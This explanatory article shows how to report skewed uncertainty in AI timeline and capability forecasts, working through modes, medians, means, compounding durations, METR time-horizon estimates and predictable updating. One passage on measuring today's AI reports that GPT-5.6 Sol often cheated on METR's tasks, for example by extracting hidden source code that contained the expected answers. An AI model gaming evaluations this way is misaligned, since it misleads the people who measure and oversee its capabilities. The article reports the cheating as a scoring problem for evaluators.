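# How to report skewed uncertainty in forecasts of AI capabilities and timelines

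## What does a single-number forecast leave out?

Most forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) take one of two forms. Some forecasters predict the date when AI will reach a milestone, such as doing the whole job of a software engineer. People in the field call this kind of forecast a timeline. Others predict the level AI will have reached by a given date, such as a score on a test. In both cases, the public usually hears a point forecast, which is a single number or date. The point forecast summarizes a predictive distribution, which may exist only in the forecaster's head. This distribution gives the probabilities of all possible outcomes, which add up to 100%. Forecasters can reduce a distribution to one number in several ways, and these can give very different numbers.

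Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes his whole probability distribution. In January 2026, he forecast when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, defines this milestone. It is one of several meanings of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as good as people at nearly all cognitive tasks. To reach this all-things-considered forecast, Kokotajlo adjusted the output of a mathematical model for what the model leaves out.

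In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, describes Kokotajlo's probability curve for when the milestone will arrive. The curve peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that the milestone arrives by then. The chance reaches 50% in 2030, and the middle 80% of the probability runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

Any of these years can be a correct report of Kokotajlo's forecast, depending on the question. A journalist who asks for the most likely year should print 2028, and one who asks for the year by which arrival has even odds should print 2030. An official writing an emergency plan may care more about 2027, since Kokotajlo sees about a 10% chance of arrival that early.

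Even the most likely date depends on how the probabilities are grouped. Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, but Ord also groups Kokotajlo's probabilities by US presidential term: 28% for the term that ends in January 2029, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. The most likely term therefore begins in 2029 and doesn't include the most likely year.

Kokotajlo no longer holds this view, so the January figures are only an illustration. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened its forecasters' medians for the same milestone by about a year and a half. In August the project shortened its timelines slightly again and made them conditional on AI advancing as fast as technically feasible. By late November, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo gave a probability of more than 50% to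 an intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert before 2029.

Everyday wording leaves it unclear which number a speaker means. Forethought quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". He could have meant that the probability peaked in those two years, or that there was a better than even chance of reaching the milestone during them. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, conceded in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the meaning of "most likely" is debatable for a timeline.

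### A running example

Suppose a forecaster thinks the time to some milestone is lognormally distributed, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The median is 4 years, and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 1. Going up one standard deviation multiplies the 4 years by *e*, about 2.72, and going down one divides them by it. The forecaster therefore sees roughly a two-in-three chance that the milestone will arrive between 1.5 and 10.9 years from now. Like Kokotajlo's forecast, this one has an early peak and a long late tail, though his tail is considerably longer.

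The **median** is the value that the outcome is equally likely to fall below or above. A **quantile**, or percentile, is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies, so the 25th percentile has 25% below it and the median is the 50th percentile. An **80% interval** runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. On a bell curve, these percentiles are 1.28 standard deviations either side of the centre. In the example, the interval therefore runs from 4 ÷ *e*^1.28, or 1.1 years, to 4 × *e*^1.28, or 14.4 years.

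The **mode** is the most likely value, where the distribution peaks. The peak is at 4 years on the logarithmic scale but earlier on the calendar. The periods from 2 to 4 years and from 4 to 8 years have the same probability, because each is a doubling and they lie on opposite sides of the centre. The later period is twice as long, so its average probability per year is half as high. If *z* is the distance from the centre in standard deviations, the time is 4 × *e*^*z* years and the height of the bell curve is proportional to *e*^(−*z*²/2). Probability per year is proportional to that height divided by the time, or *e*^(−*z*²/2 − *z*), which is largest at *z* = −1. The mode is therefore 4 ÷ *e*, or about 1.5 years. The chance of arrival by then is 16%, the share of a bell curve that lies more than one standard deviation below its centre.

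The **mean** is the probability-weighted average of all outcomes. It is higher than the median here because going one standard deviation up from the median adds 6.9 years, while going one down subtracts only 2.5. The mean of a lognormal distribution is the median multiplied by *e* raised to half the square of the logarithmic standard deviation. Here that multiplier is *e*^0.5, or 1.65, which gives a mean of 6.6 years. This is half a standard deviation above the median on the log scale, so the probability of arrival by then is 69%.

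**Skew** is the asymmetry of a distribution. On a symmetric bell curve, the mode, median and mean are the same, so it doesn't matter which one a forecaster reports. A right-skewed distribution has a longer tail towards high values or late dates. Usually, as here, its mode is the smallest of the three and its mean the largest. Readers can check for skew without seeing the curve by comparing the distances from the median to the two ends of the interval. In the example, these are 2.9 years and 10.4 years. Lifland's December 2025 forecast of when an AI would fully automate the coding work of a leading AI project, which the AI Futures Project published, was far more skewed. His 10th percentile was mid-2027, his median mid-2032 and his 90th percentile 2085, so the interval extended 5 years before the median and more than 52 years after it.

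| Summary of the running example | Calculation | Value | Chance of arrival by then | Value with a 10% chance of "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 4 ÷ *e*^1.28 | 1.1 years | 10% | 1.2 years |
| Mode | 4 ÷ *e* | 1.5 years | 16% | 1.5 years |
| Median | 4 | 4 years | 50% | 4.6 years |
| Mean | 4 × *e*^0.5 | 6.6 years | 69% | infinite |
| 90th percentile | 4 × *e*^1.28 | 14.4 years | 90% | no finite value |

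A single number leaves out the spread, whichever row the forecaster picks. Ord thinks almost everyone would take "4 years" to mean something like "between 3 and 5 years", but that window has a 20% chance in the running example. He also suspects that much of the disagreement over timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions. One forecaster might stress that the milestone could come within two years, and another that it will probably take more than three. Both are right in the running example, where the chances are 24% and 61%.

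Reducing Ord's own forecast to a single number would lose as much information. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) reports his forecast for AI that could take over the world and would at least double the rate of scientific progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from about three years away to more than a hundred. A reader who saw only "2038" would be unlikely to guess that Ord allows about a 10% chance that such AI arrives within three years.

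Forecasters who use a model often run it thousands of times, varying uncertain inputs such as the present speed of progress, to get a distribution of arrival dates. They may also run it once with every input at its median. The date from that single run can be mistaken for the median arrival date. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the two separately because they sometimes differ significantly.

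### When the milestone may never come

The table's last column allows for the possibility that a milestone never arrives, either because it is impossible or because people stop trying to reach it. The plain lognormal rules this out. Suppose the forecaster gives this a 10% chance and leaves the rest of the forecast unchanged. The probability of arrival by any given date then falls to nine-tenths of its former value, so the overall probability reaches 50% when the original curve reaches 50 ÷ 0.9, or 55.6%. That happens 0.14 standard deviations above the centre, at 4 × *e*^0.14, or 4.6 years.

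With a 10% chance that the milestone never arrives, the mean wait is now infinite, because any chance of an infinite wait makes the average infinite. The forecaster can still report a mean of 6.6 years conditional on the milestone arriving, but only by stating that condition and its 90% probability. The 80% interval also loses its upper end, because no date is late enough to give a 90% chance of arrival, while the peak stays at 1.5 years.

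This difficulty also arises in real forecasts that don't mention "never". On December 30, 2025, in a distribution slightly older than the one Ord describes, Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. To compute a mean, he would have to divide that 6% between dates such as 2060 and 2300 and the possibility that AGI never arrives. The mean would depend heavily on that split, which he would have to guess with almost no evidence. His median doesn't depend on the split, but a forecaster who thinks "never" is more likely than not has no median date to give.

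### Dates and levels

The points so far apply to forecasts of a date. Other forecasts are of a level, such as the score the best AI system will have on a given benchmark (a standard set of test problems) at the end of next year. There will be a best score on that date whatever happens, so "never" is not a possible outcome, and because the score cannot exceed 100%, its mean is always finite.

If AI keeps the abilities it gains, the chance that it reaches a milestone within 4 years equals the chance that its level 4 years from now is at or above the threshold. In the running example, that chance is 50% if we leave out the possibility of "never". The date forecast doesn't show how far below the threshold AI will be at 4 years in the other half of cases.

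Right skew also means different things for dates and capability levels. In a right-skewed forecast of a date, the long tail covers slow futures, where the milestone comes decades late, while in a right-skewed forecast of a level, it covers fast futures, where AI is far more capable than expected. Readers therefore need to know which quantity is being forecast to interpret "skewed to the right".

A reader also can't safely infer one forecast from the other. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. But a forecaster can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still have a long timeline if he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close such intelligence is. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and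 Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades.

### May the number differ from the most likely outcome?

A forecaster with the distribution in the running example can truthfully answer "1.5 years" (the mode), "4 years" (the median) or "6.6 years" (the mean), as long as the answer is labelled correctly. If they give the mode, they name a date that they think is 84% likely to pass without the milestone. The median avoids that problem, but it doesn't mark any distinctive feature of the curve, which is Ord's complaint about 2030 in Kokotajlo's distribution. The mean depends on the far tail, which the forecaster knows least about.

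A forecaster can report a number other than the outcome they think most likely (the mode), because the median and the mean are as much part of their belief. Whether the number must differ from the mode depends on what it is for. Formally, it depends on a loss function, a rule that assigns a penalty to each forecast error based on its size and direction.

Practitioners disagree about whether it is fair to present the most likely year (the mode) as the forecast. In the forum discussion of Ord's *Broad Timelines*, one reader objected that building a public scenario around the mode felt "a bit disingenuous" when its authors' medians were later. One author replied that he saw nothing wrong with using the mode, provided that the forecaster is open about it and that it lies between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles. In the running example, the mode is at the 16th percentile, just inside that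 range. Adding a 10% chance of "never" moves it to the 14th percentile, just outside the range, although the most likely date is still 1.5 years away.

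## Why are forecasts about AI skewed?

The running example used a right-skewed curve without explaining the skew. Much of the skew comes from arithmetic, so a forecaster whose uncertainty about every input is symmetric can still end up with a skewed forecast. Not all of these arithmetic effects skew forecasts towards late dates, and the strength of each depends on whether the uncertain quantities are correlated.

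### Dates have a floor and no ceiling

A milestone that AI hasn't reached can't arrive before today, but it could be delayed indefinitely. Suppose a forecaster draws a symmetric bell curve centred 4 years from now, with a standard deviation of 4 years. Today is one standard deviation below the centre, so the curve puts 16% of the probability in the past. The forecaster has to move that 16% into the future, which makes the curve asymmetric. This matters only when the spread is large compared with the time from today to the centre. If the centre is 40 years away and the standard deviation is still 4 years, almost none of the curve lies in the past.

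Waiting for a breakthrough also produces skew. Suppose the breakthrough has a 20% chance of coming each year if it hasn't come already. The first year is the most likely, because the second year's chance is 20% of the remaining 80%, or 16%, and later years have smaller chances still. The breakthrough has a 49% chance of coming within three years, but an 11% chance of taking more than ten.

Doubt about the yearly chance lengthens this tail. If the forecaster thinks it is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, the chance of a breakthrough in the first year is still 20%, but the chance of waiting more than ten years rises to 19%. The years are now correlated, because a year without the breakthrough is evidence that the yearly chance is low, which makes another such year more likely.

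### Adding up the most likely durations

Many people forecast a milestone by listing the steps it requires and estimating how long each will take. Suppose there are five consecutive steps, and the duration of each is lognormal with a median of 1 year and a logarithmic standard deviation of 0.8. The most likely duration of each step is *e*^(−0.64), or 0.53 years. A forecaster who adds up the five most likely durations gets 2.6 years.

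If the five steps are independent, the chance of finishing them all within 2.6 years is only about 1%. A step can take at most half a year less than its most likely duration, but it can take several years more. Each step has a 19% chance of taking more than two years, so there is a 66% chance that at least one of them will.

The means of the steps add up to the mean of the total, even if the steps are correlated. Each step has a mean of *e*^0.32, or 1.38 years, so the total has a mean of 6.9 years. The total's mode and median have no simple formula, but the Fenton–Wilkinson approximation estimates them by treating the total as a single lognormal with the correct mean and variance. The variance is 1.7 for each step and 8.5 for the total, so the total's squared logarithmic standard deviation is ln(1 + 8.5 ÷ 6.9²), or about 0.165. This gives a median of 6.9 ÷ *e*^(0.165 ÷ 2), or 6.3 years, and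 a mode of 6.9 ÷ *e*^(1.5 × 0.165), or 5.4 years. The approximation is close, since a shifted lognormal that also matches the total's skewness gives the same median and a mode of 5.2 years. Adding the medians is a smaller mistake than adding the modes, but it gives 5 years, which has only a 28% chance of being enough.

| Correlation between the logarithms of the step durations | Mode of total | Median of total | Mean of total | 80% interval | Chance of finishing within 2.6 years |
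|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 years | 6.3 years | 6.9 years | 3.8 to 10.7 years | about 1% |
| 0.5 | 3.8 years | 5.7 years | 6.9 years | 2.5 to 12.6 years | 11% |
| Perfect | 2.6 years | 5.0 years | 6.9 years | 1.8 to 13.9 years | 21% |

Steps are positively correlated when they share a cause, such as a shortage of chips that slows all of them. As the correlation rises, the error from adding up the modes shrinks, and with perfect correlation the sum is the right mode. But the total becomes more skewed, because short steps offset long ones less often. Negative correlation narrows the distribution of the total. It could arise if a company responds to a delay in one step by moving staff to the next.

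A commenter raised the adding-up problem with Lifland in the discussion of *Checking in on AI-2027*, an October 2025 forum post that compared the scenario's early predictions with events. Lifland had written that the scenario's timeline was close to most of its authors' modes. The commenter understood the authors to have worked forward by repeatedly asking what was most likely to happen next, and argued that with right-skewed durations this method gives a date earlier than even the overall mode.

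Lifland replied that he had meant only the most likely arrival year of a "superhuman coder", an AI that could take over the programming in AI research. A mode read from the distribution of arrival years avoids the adding-up error. For most other choices in the scenario, he thought the mode wasn't well defined, because it depends on how the forecaster groups the possibilities. He said the authors chose what felt most likely at each point, mostly without calculating it, but also tried to keep the whole trajectory plausible.

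His example was algorithmic breakthroughs. Any particular breakthrough is unlikely in any particular month, so a writer who always picks the most likely event might never include one. The authors expected some breakthroughs before the superhuman coder, so they included the ones they thought most likely, even though each might have had less than a 50% chance of coming so soon.

Another commenter objected that the most likely path through many events is atypical. If every pixel of an image has a 51% chance of being black and a 49% chance of being white, the most likely image is entirely black, yet nearly all the images this process produces are about 49% white. Similarly, if a scenario has ten possible surprises, each with an independent 30% chance, the most likely path contains no surprises. But that path has a probability of only 2.8%, and the most likely number of surprises is three. The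 commenter suggested choosing the quantity that matters, such as the number of breakthroughs by a given date, and taking its mode.

A scenario that leaves out surprises is too fast if those surprises would be delays, but too slow if they would be breakthroughs. Lifland agreed on the AXRP podcast that many of the scenario's concrete details are unlikely, since any real future will contain unlikely events.

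### Dividing by an uncertain growth rate

Forecasters often extrapolate exponential growth, usually with data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon doubled every four months on METR's original chart. At that rate, six doublings would take two years and raise the horizon from 16 hours to about 1,000, roughly half a year of full-time work.

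Six doublings take 2 years at three doublings a year, 3 years at two a year, and 1.5 years at four a year. Slowing from three doublings a year to two therefore adds a year, while speeding up to four removes only half a year. If the three rates are equally likely, the median is still 2 years but the mean is 2.2. Slower rates lengthen the tail quickly, and at half a doubling a year the wait is 12 years.

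For a forecast of a level, the same three rates put the long tail on the fast side. After two years they give four, six or eight doublings, which multiply the horizon by 16, 64 or 256. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes her forecast of the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026, which had a median of 24 hours and 20th and 80th percentiles of around 15 and 40 hours. The 80th percentile is 16 hours above the median and the 20th is only 9 hours below it, but both differ from it by a factor of about 1.6 or 1.7. Almost all the skew in her forecast comes from using hours to measure a quantity that grows by doubling.

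Whether division skews a forecast date depends on which quantity has symmetric uncertainty. For example, a forecaster who considers 3, 4 and 5 months per doubling equally likely gets a symmetric forecast of 18, 24 or 30 months for six doublings.

A right-skewed growth rate can even cancel the effect. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic and estimated that the company's index of benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, which extends more than twice as far above the estimate as below it. At 1.9 times the old pace, a year's worth of the old progress takes 6.3 months, with an interval of 4.3 to 8.0 months that extends slightly further on the early side. METR considered the acceleration very uncertain and gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3 times.

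How much of this skew remains depends on how strongly doubling times are correlated over time. If one of the three original rates holds throughout, six doublings take 18, 24 or 36 months, with a standard deviation of 7.5 months. If instead each doubling independently takes 3, 4 or 6 months, the mean is still 26 months, but the standard deviation falls to 3.1 months and the distribution of the total is nearly symmetric. A forecaster who expects fast and slow periods to alternate should therefore give a less skewed forecast than one who doesn't know the long-run rate.

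### Running a model on median inputs

The AI Futures Project reports a single run on median inputs separately from the median of its simulations, and the five-step example shows why. The single run gives 5 years, while the median of the simulations would be 6.3 years.

The single run can also give too late a date. Suppose two independent research routes lead to a milestone, and the time to complete each follows the running example's distribution, with a median of 4 years. A run on median inputs gives 4 years whether the milestone needs both routes or only one. But the chance of completing both within 4 years is 25%, and the chance of completing at least one is 75%. The milestone's true median is 6.9 years if it needs both routes and 2.3 years if either is enough. Positive correlation between the routes shrinks these gaps, and if the routes are perfectly correlated, both true medians are 4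 years.

A single run with the median input gives the median date when only one input is uncertain and raising it always moves the date in the same direction, as with the growth rate in the six-doublings example. A single run is least reliable with yes-or-no inputs. If there is a 30% chance of a ten-year halt in chip supplies, the median input is "no halt", so the run leaves the halt out.

A model's simulations don't account for factors it omits, and those factors can make its forecasts too early or too late. In January 2026, Lifland's median for the full automation of coding was about 1.5 years later than the model's. For AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, his median was 1.5 years earlier than the model's. He thought the model underestimated the speed of progress after coding was automated, because it left out the automation of hardware research and of the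 wider economy.

### Measuring today's AI

Forecasters are also uncertain about where AI stands now. METR first estimates how long each test task takes a skilled person, usually by paying professionals to attempt it. METR then fits an S-shaped logistic curve to an AI model's successes and failures, as described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time.

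The estimates have very uneven 95% intervals. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Cotra gives about 12 hours for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was harder to score because it often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated its time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if the cheating attempts are discarded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. None of the intervals covers the uncertainty about how to score cheating.

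| AI model | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Doublings from estimate to lower end | Doublings from estimate to upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 1.2 | 1.8 |
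| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 2.4 | 7.3 |

Part of the imbalance comes from the scale. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes how METR fits its curve to the logarithm of human task time. An error of one doubling from 16 hours is therefore 8 hours downwards but 16 hours upwards. The last two columns remove this effect by counting in doublings, but the upper side is still longer.

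The rest comes largely from a shortage of very long tasks in METR's suite. Successes on many short and medium tasks rule out a low horizon, but only failures on long tasks can rule out a high one. Cotra adds that METR more often has to guess how long people would need for the very long tasks. When METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of 8 hours or longer from 14 to 31, the intervals for recent models became significantly tighter, especially at the upper end. The skew therefore comes partly from the test, and adding long tasks can reduce it.

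In November 2026, METR released results from a suite with much longer tasks. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a press report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report gives a doubling time of 3.6 months.

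This kind of measurement error stretches the early tail, unlike the effects that stretch the late one. Suppose a forecaster predicts when the horizon will reach 1,000 hours, assuming it doubles every four months. The wait is 26 months from GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.3 hours, 31 months from the lower end of the interval, 5 hours, and 19 months from the upper end, 40 hours. The date could therefore be 7 months earlier than the central estimate but only 5 months later. The effect is stronger if the forecaster also estimates the growth rate from recent measurements, because a latest reading that is too low makes both the starting point and the growth rate too low.

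Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who takes the growth rate from the period when AI was advancing through the 2-to-30-minute range will expect later doublings too soon.

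Success on a test may also overstate what AI can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that horizons at 80% success inside AI companies are about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam acknowledges that exponential growth soon closes such gaps, since even a 100-fold gap is only about seven doublings. At four months per doubling, the gaps he finds would delay a forecast by around 20 months. But he argues that the horizon for real work is growing much more slowly than the forecasts assumed, which would make the delay longer. His OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A forecaster who takes the gap seriously has to add probability to late dates, even though METR's intervals stretch towards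 early ones.

### Ceilings reverse the skew

Benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, so a forecast near the top has more room below it than above. Suppose the record on a benchmark is 80%, and a forecaster's median for next year's record is 95%. The actual record can be at most 5 points above that median but up to 15 points below it, since a record can't go down. Faulty questions lower the ceiling. If 3% of the answer keys are wrong, an AI that answers everything correctly scores 97%.

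*AI 2027* forecast a score of 85% in mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems. According to *Checking in on AI-2027*, the best result by late September was 82%. The gap was only three points, but a commenter calculated that the score had risen by just 1.8 points in the previous four months. At that pace, reaching 85% would take nearly seven more months. When progress slows near a ceiling, forecasts have a long tail on the side of slow progress, which means low scores in a forecast of the score on a given date and late dates in a forecast of when a given score will be reached.

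Right skew returns when an AI's underlying ability is inferred from a score near the ceiling. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of the tasks in a test, with a margin of error of 5 points either way. The odds of success are 9 to 1 at 90%, 5.7 to 1 at 85% and 19 to 1 at 95%. Lowering the score by 5 points therefore divides the odds by 1.6, while raising it by 5 points multiplies them by 2.1. A logistic curve like METR's relates ability to these odds, so the range of plausible abilities extends further above the estimate than below it.

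The ceiling on benchmark scores skews forecasts more when results on different problems are correlated. Take a benchmark of 100 problems and an AI with a 95% chance of solving each. If the problems are independent, the standard deviation of the score is 2.2 points and the chance of a perfect score is 0.6%. Now suppose the problems form ten groups of ten, and each group depends on one skill that the AI either has or lacks. The mean is still 95%, but the standard deviation rises to 6.9 points and the chance of a perfect score rises to 60%. The mode and the median are now both 100%, so a forecast that uses either one will be exactly right or too high.

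## If you know which way you are likely to be wrong, should you change the number?

A forecaster who says "2028, but it will probably be later" may mean that their forecasts are too early on average, which is a bias they should correct by moving the number. Or they may mean that 2028 is the most likely year but most of the probability lies after it. In that case the distribution is skewed, and they can keep 2028 if they label it as the mode.

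### Bias and skew

Take the error of a date forecast to be the outcome minus the forecast, so that a positive error means the milestone came later than forecast. The bias is the average error. Statisticians often score forecasts by the average of the squared errors, which has two parts:

mean squared error = variance of the errors + bias²

To see why, we can write each error as the bias plus a deviation from it. Squaring the sum gives the squared bias plus the squared deviation plus twice the bias times the deviation. The last term averages to zero because the deviations do.

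Adding the same number of years to every forecast changes the bias but not the variance. Suppose a forecaster's milestones arrive on average 2 years later than forecast, and the errors have a standard deviation of 3 years. The mean squared error is 9 + 4, or 13. If the forecaster adds 2 years to every forecast, it falls to 9. Shifting by a known bias always lowers the mean squared error, but it makes some individual forecasts worse. For example, a forecast that would have been exactly right is now 2 years too late.

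In the running example, the arrival time has a variance of 74.7, and the mode, median and mean compare as follows.

| Number reported | Chance that the milestone comes later | Average error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode, 1.5 years | 84% | 5.1 years | 101.0 |
| Median, 4 years | 50% | 2.6 years | 81.5 |
| Mean, 6.6 years | 31% | 0 years | 74.7 |

The milestone will probably come later than the mode. A forecaster who thinks it will probably come later than their median should pick a later median, because the chances on either side of a median are equal. There is a 69% chance that the milestone comes before the mean of 6.6 years, but the mean's average error is still zero. When the milestone comes before the mean, it is early by 3.7 years on average, and when it comes after, it is late by 8.2 years on average. Weighted by their probabilities, these errors are about 2.5 years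 each, so they cancel out.

The mode has an average error of 5.1 years and the median has one of 2.6 years, but either is a mistake only if someone uses it as a mean. A sound median can have a large average error, so the way to check a set of medians for bias is to count how many outcomes fall above their medians, which should be about half. This matters for AI because most published forecasts are medians.

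### Expecting to change your mind

A forecaster can also look for bias by asking how the forecast is likely to change. In *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, explains that today's probability must equal the expected value of tomorrow's. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a reference page with the same title, gives the rule's other names, including the law of iterated expectations. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E that may or may not appear:

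P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given no E) × P(no E)

If the right side were higher than the left, the forecaster would expect to become more confident on average, and should become more confident now.

A good forecaster can still sometimes predict the direction of the next change, though many readers assume otherwise. In his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to read the result in a newspaper. There is a 99% chance that their confidence will rise by 1 point and a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points, so the expected change is zero even though the direction is almost certain.

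The running example works the same way. The forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival within 4 years. The milestone has an 8.3% chance of arriving in the first year, which would raise the probability to 100%. If it doesn't arrive that year, the probability falls to 45.5%. So 50% is correct today, even though the forecaster is 92% sure of lowering it within a year.

*Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) describes this pattern for events that could happen at any time before a deadline, such as the death of a head of state. Forecasters usually lower their probability a little each week, but there is a small chance they will have to raise it a lot. Lewis warns that forecasters who anticipate the decline by going straight to 0% will be overconfident.

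The likely direction of a change therefore doesn't prove that a forecast is biased, but the expected size of the change can. Carlsmith imagines someone who is 80% sure that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". This person would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if they saw that GPT-6 was scary smart, and at 10% if it wasn't. Their probability today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. If they say 10% today because the danger still feels remote, they are biased and should correct for it before GPT-6 appears.

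Carlsmith found a similar mistake in his own work. He had published a 5% probability of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% probability that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then. Together these implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI was built. He expected to be much more worried than that when facing such a system, so he decided 5% was too low.

This test needs no track record, but it requires forecasters to trust their later judgment. Someone with a fear of flying knows that they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, but Carlsmith says they shouldn't raise their estimate beforehand.

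Conservation of expected evidence also limits how likely a forecast is to rise by a large factor. The chance that a probability will later be *x* times as high can't exceed 1/*x*. A forecaster who gives a 5% chance of AGI by some date can think it at most 50% likely that they will ever give 10%. If they thought it 60% likely, those cases alone would contribute 6% to the average of their possible later forecasts, which has to equal 5%.

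Within that limit, people can reasonably expect to become more worried about something they think unlikely. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace, an AI researcher, with the example of a boat on a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and, if there is one, a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. The passengers' risk of death is now 8%. They will probably see no sign, and their risk will then rise to 10%, but they will still probably survive.

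People still disagree about what a forecaster should do after several changes in the same direction. Some say the forecaster should "update all the way" at once. In the discussion of *Somewhat against "just update all the way"*, a commenter objected that nobody can tell how far "all the way" is until the updates have stopped. The rule supports only moving now by the average of the changes the forecaster expects, including unlikely large ones in the other direction.

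### Why a sound median drifts later

Conservation of expected evidence applies to probabilities and means but not to medians, so a forecaster can expect their median date to move later without having made a mistake.

Suppose two years pass in the running example without the milestone, and the forecaster learns nothing else. The forecaster removes the 24% probability assigned to those two years and scales the remaining 76% up to 100%. Medical statisticians do the same for patients who have already survived for some time. To find such a patient's chance of surviving to a later date, they divide the original chance of surviving to that date by the original chance of surviving until now (Heller, 2026, *Conditional Survival*).

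The new median is the date that splits the remaining 76% in half, leaving 38% of the original probability after it. That date is 0.31 standard deviations above the centre, so the median moves from year 4 to 4 × *e*^0.31, or about year 5.5.

| Years passed without the milestone | Chance of waiting this long | Median arrival, from the original start | Median wait from now | Mean arrival, from the original start |
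|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | year 4.0 | 4.0 years | year 6.6 |
| 1 | 92% | year 4.4 | 3.4 years | year 7.1 |
| 2 | 76% | year 5.5 | 3.5 years | year 8.3 |
| 4 | 50% | year 7.9 | 3.9 years | year 11.1 |
| 8 | 24% | year 12.8 | 4.8 years | year 16.8 |

Every median in the table follows from the forecaster's original curve. It still looks to an observer as if the forecaster keeps making excuses, because eight years after saying "4 years", they say "5 more years".

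The forecaster couldn't have avoided the drift by saying 5.5 years at the start, because the chance of arrival by then was 62%, which is too high for a median. The mean also moves later if the milestone doesn't come, but the cases where it arrives early balance this exactly. There is a 24% chance that it comes within two years, at 1.2 years on average, and a 76% chance that the mean moves to 8.3 years. Weighted by probability, these average 6.6 years, the original mean. The same calculation for the median gives about 4.4 years, which is later than the original median of 4.

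The drift is large only if the forecaster gave early arrival a substantial chance. With a bell curve centred on year 4 and a standard deviation of 1 year, two years without the event move the median later by about ten days. By contrast, in the earlier example of a breakthrough with a 20% chance each year, the median is always about three years away, so the median date moves a full year later with every year that passes without the breakthrough.

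*Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction* points out that the passage of time is often evidence in itself, but it is seldom the only evidence. In AI, two years without the milestone will also bring new models and test results, which can cancel the drift or add to it. If the running example's median moved from year 4 to year 7 in two years, waiting would explain only half of the change. The forecaster should be able to name the news that explains the rest.

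### The record of AI forecasts

Several expert panels have underestimated AI. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the subject, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their forecasts with AI's scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and with its gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. On average, the experts had given these four outcomes a 24.6% chance and the superforecasters 9.7%. For the Olympiad result alone, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

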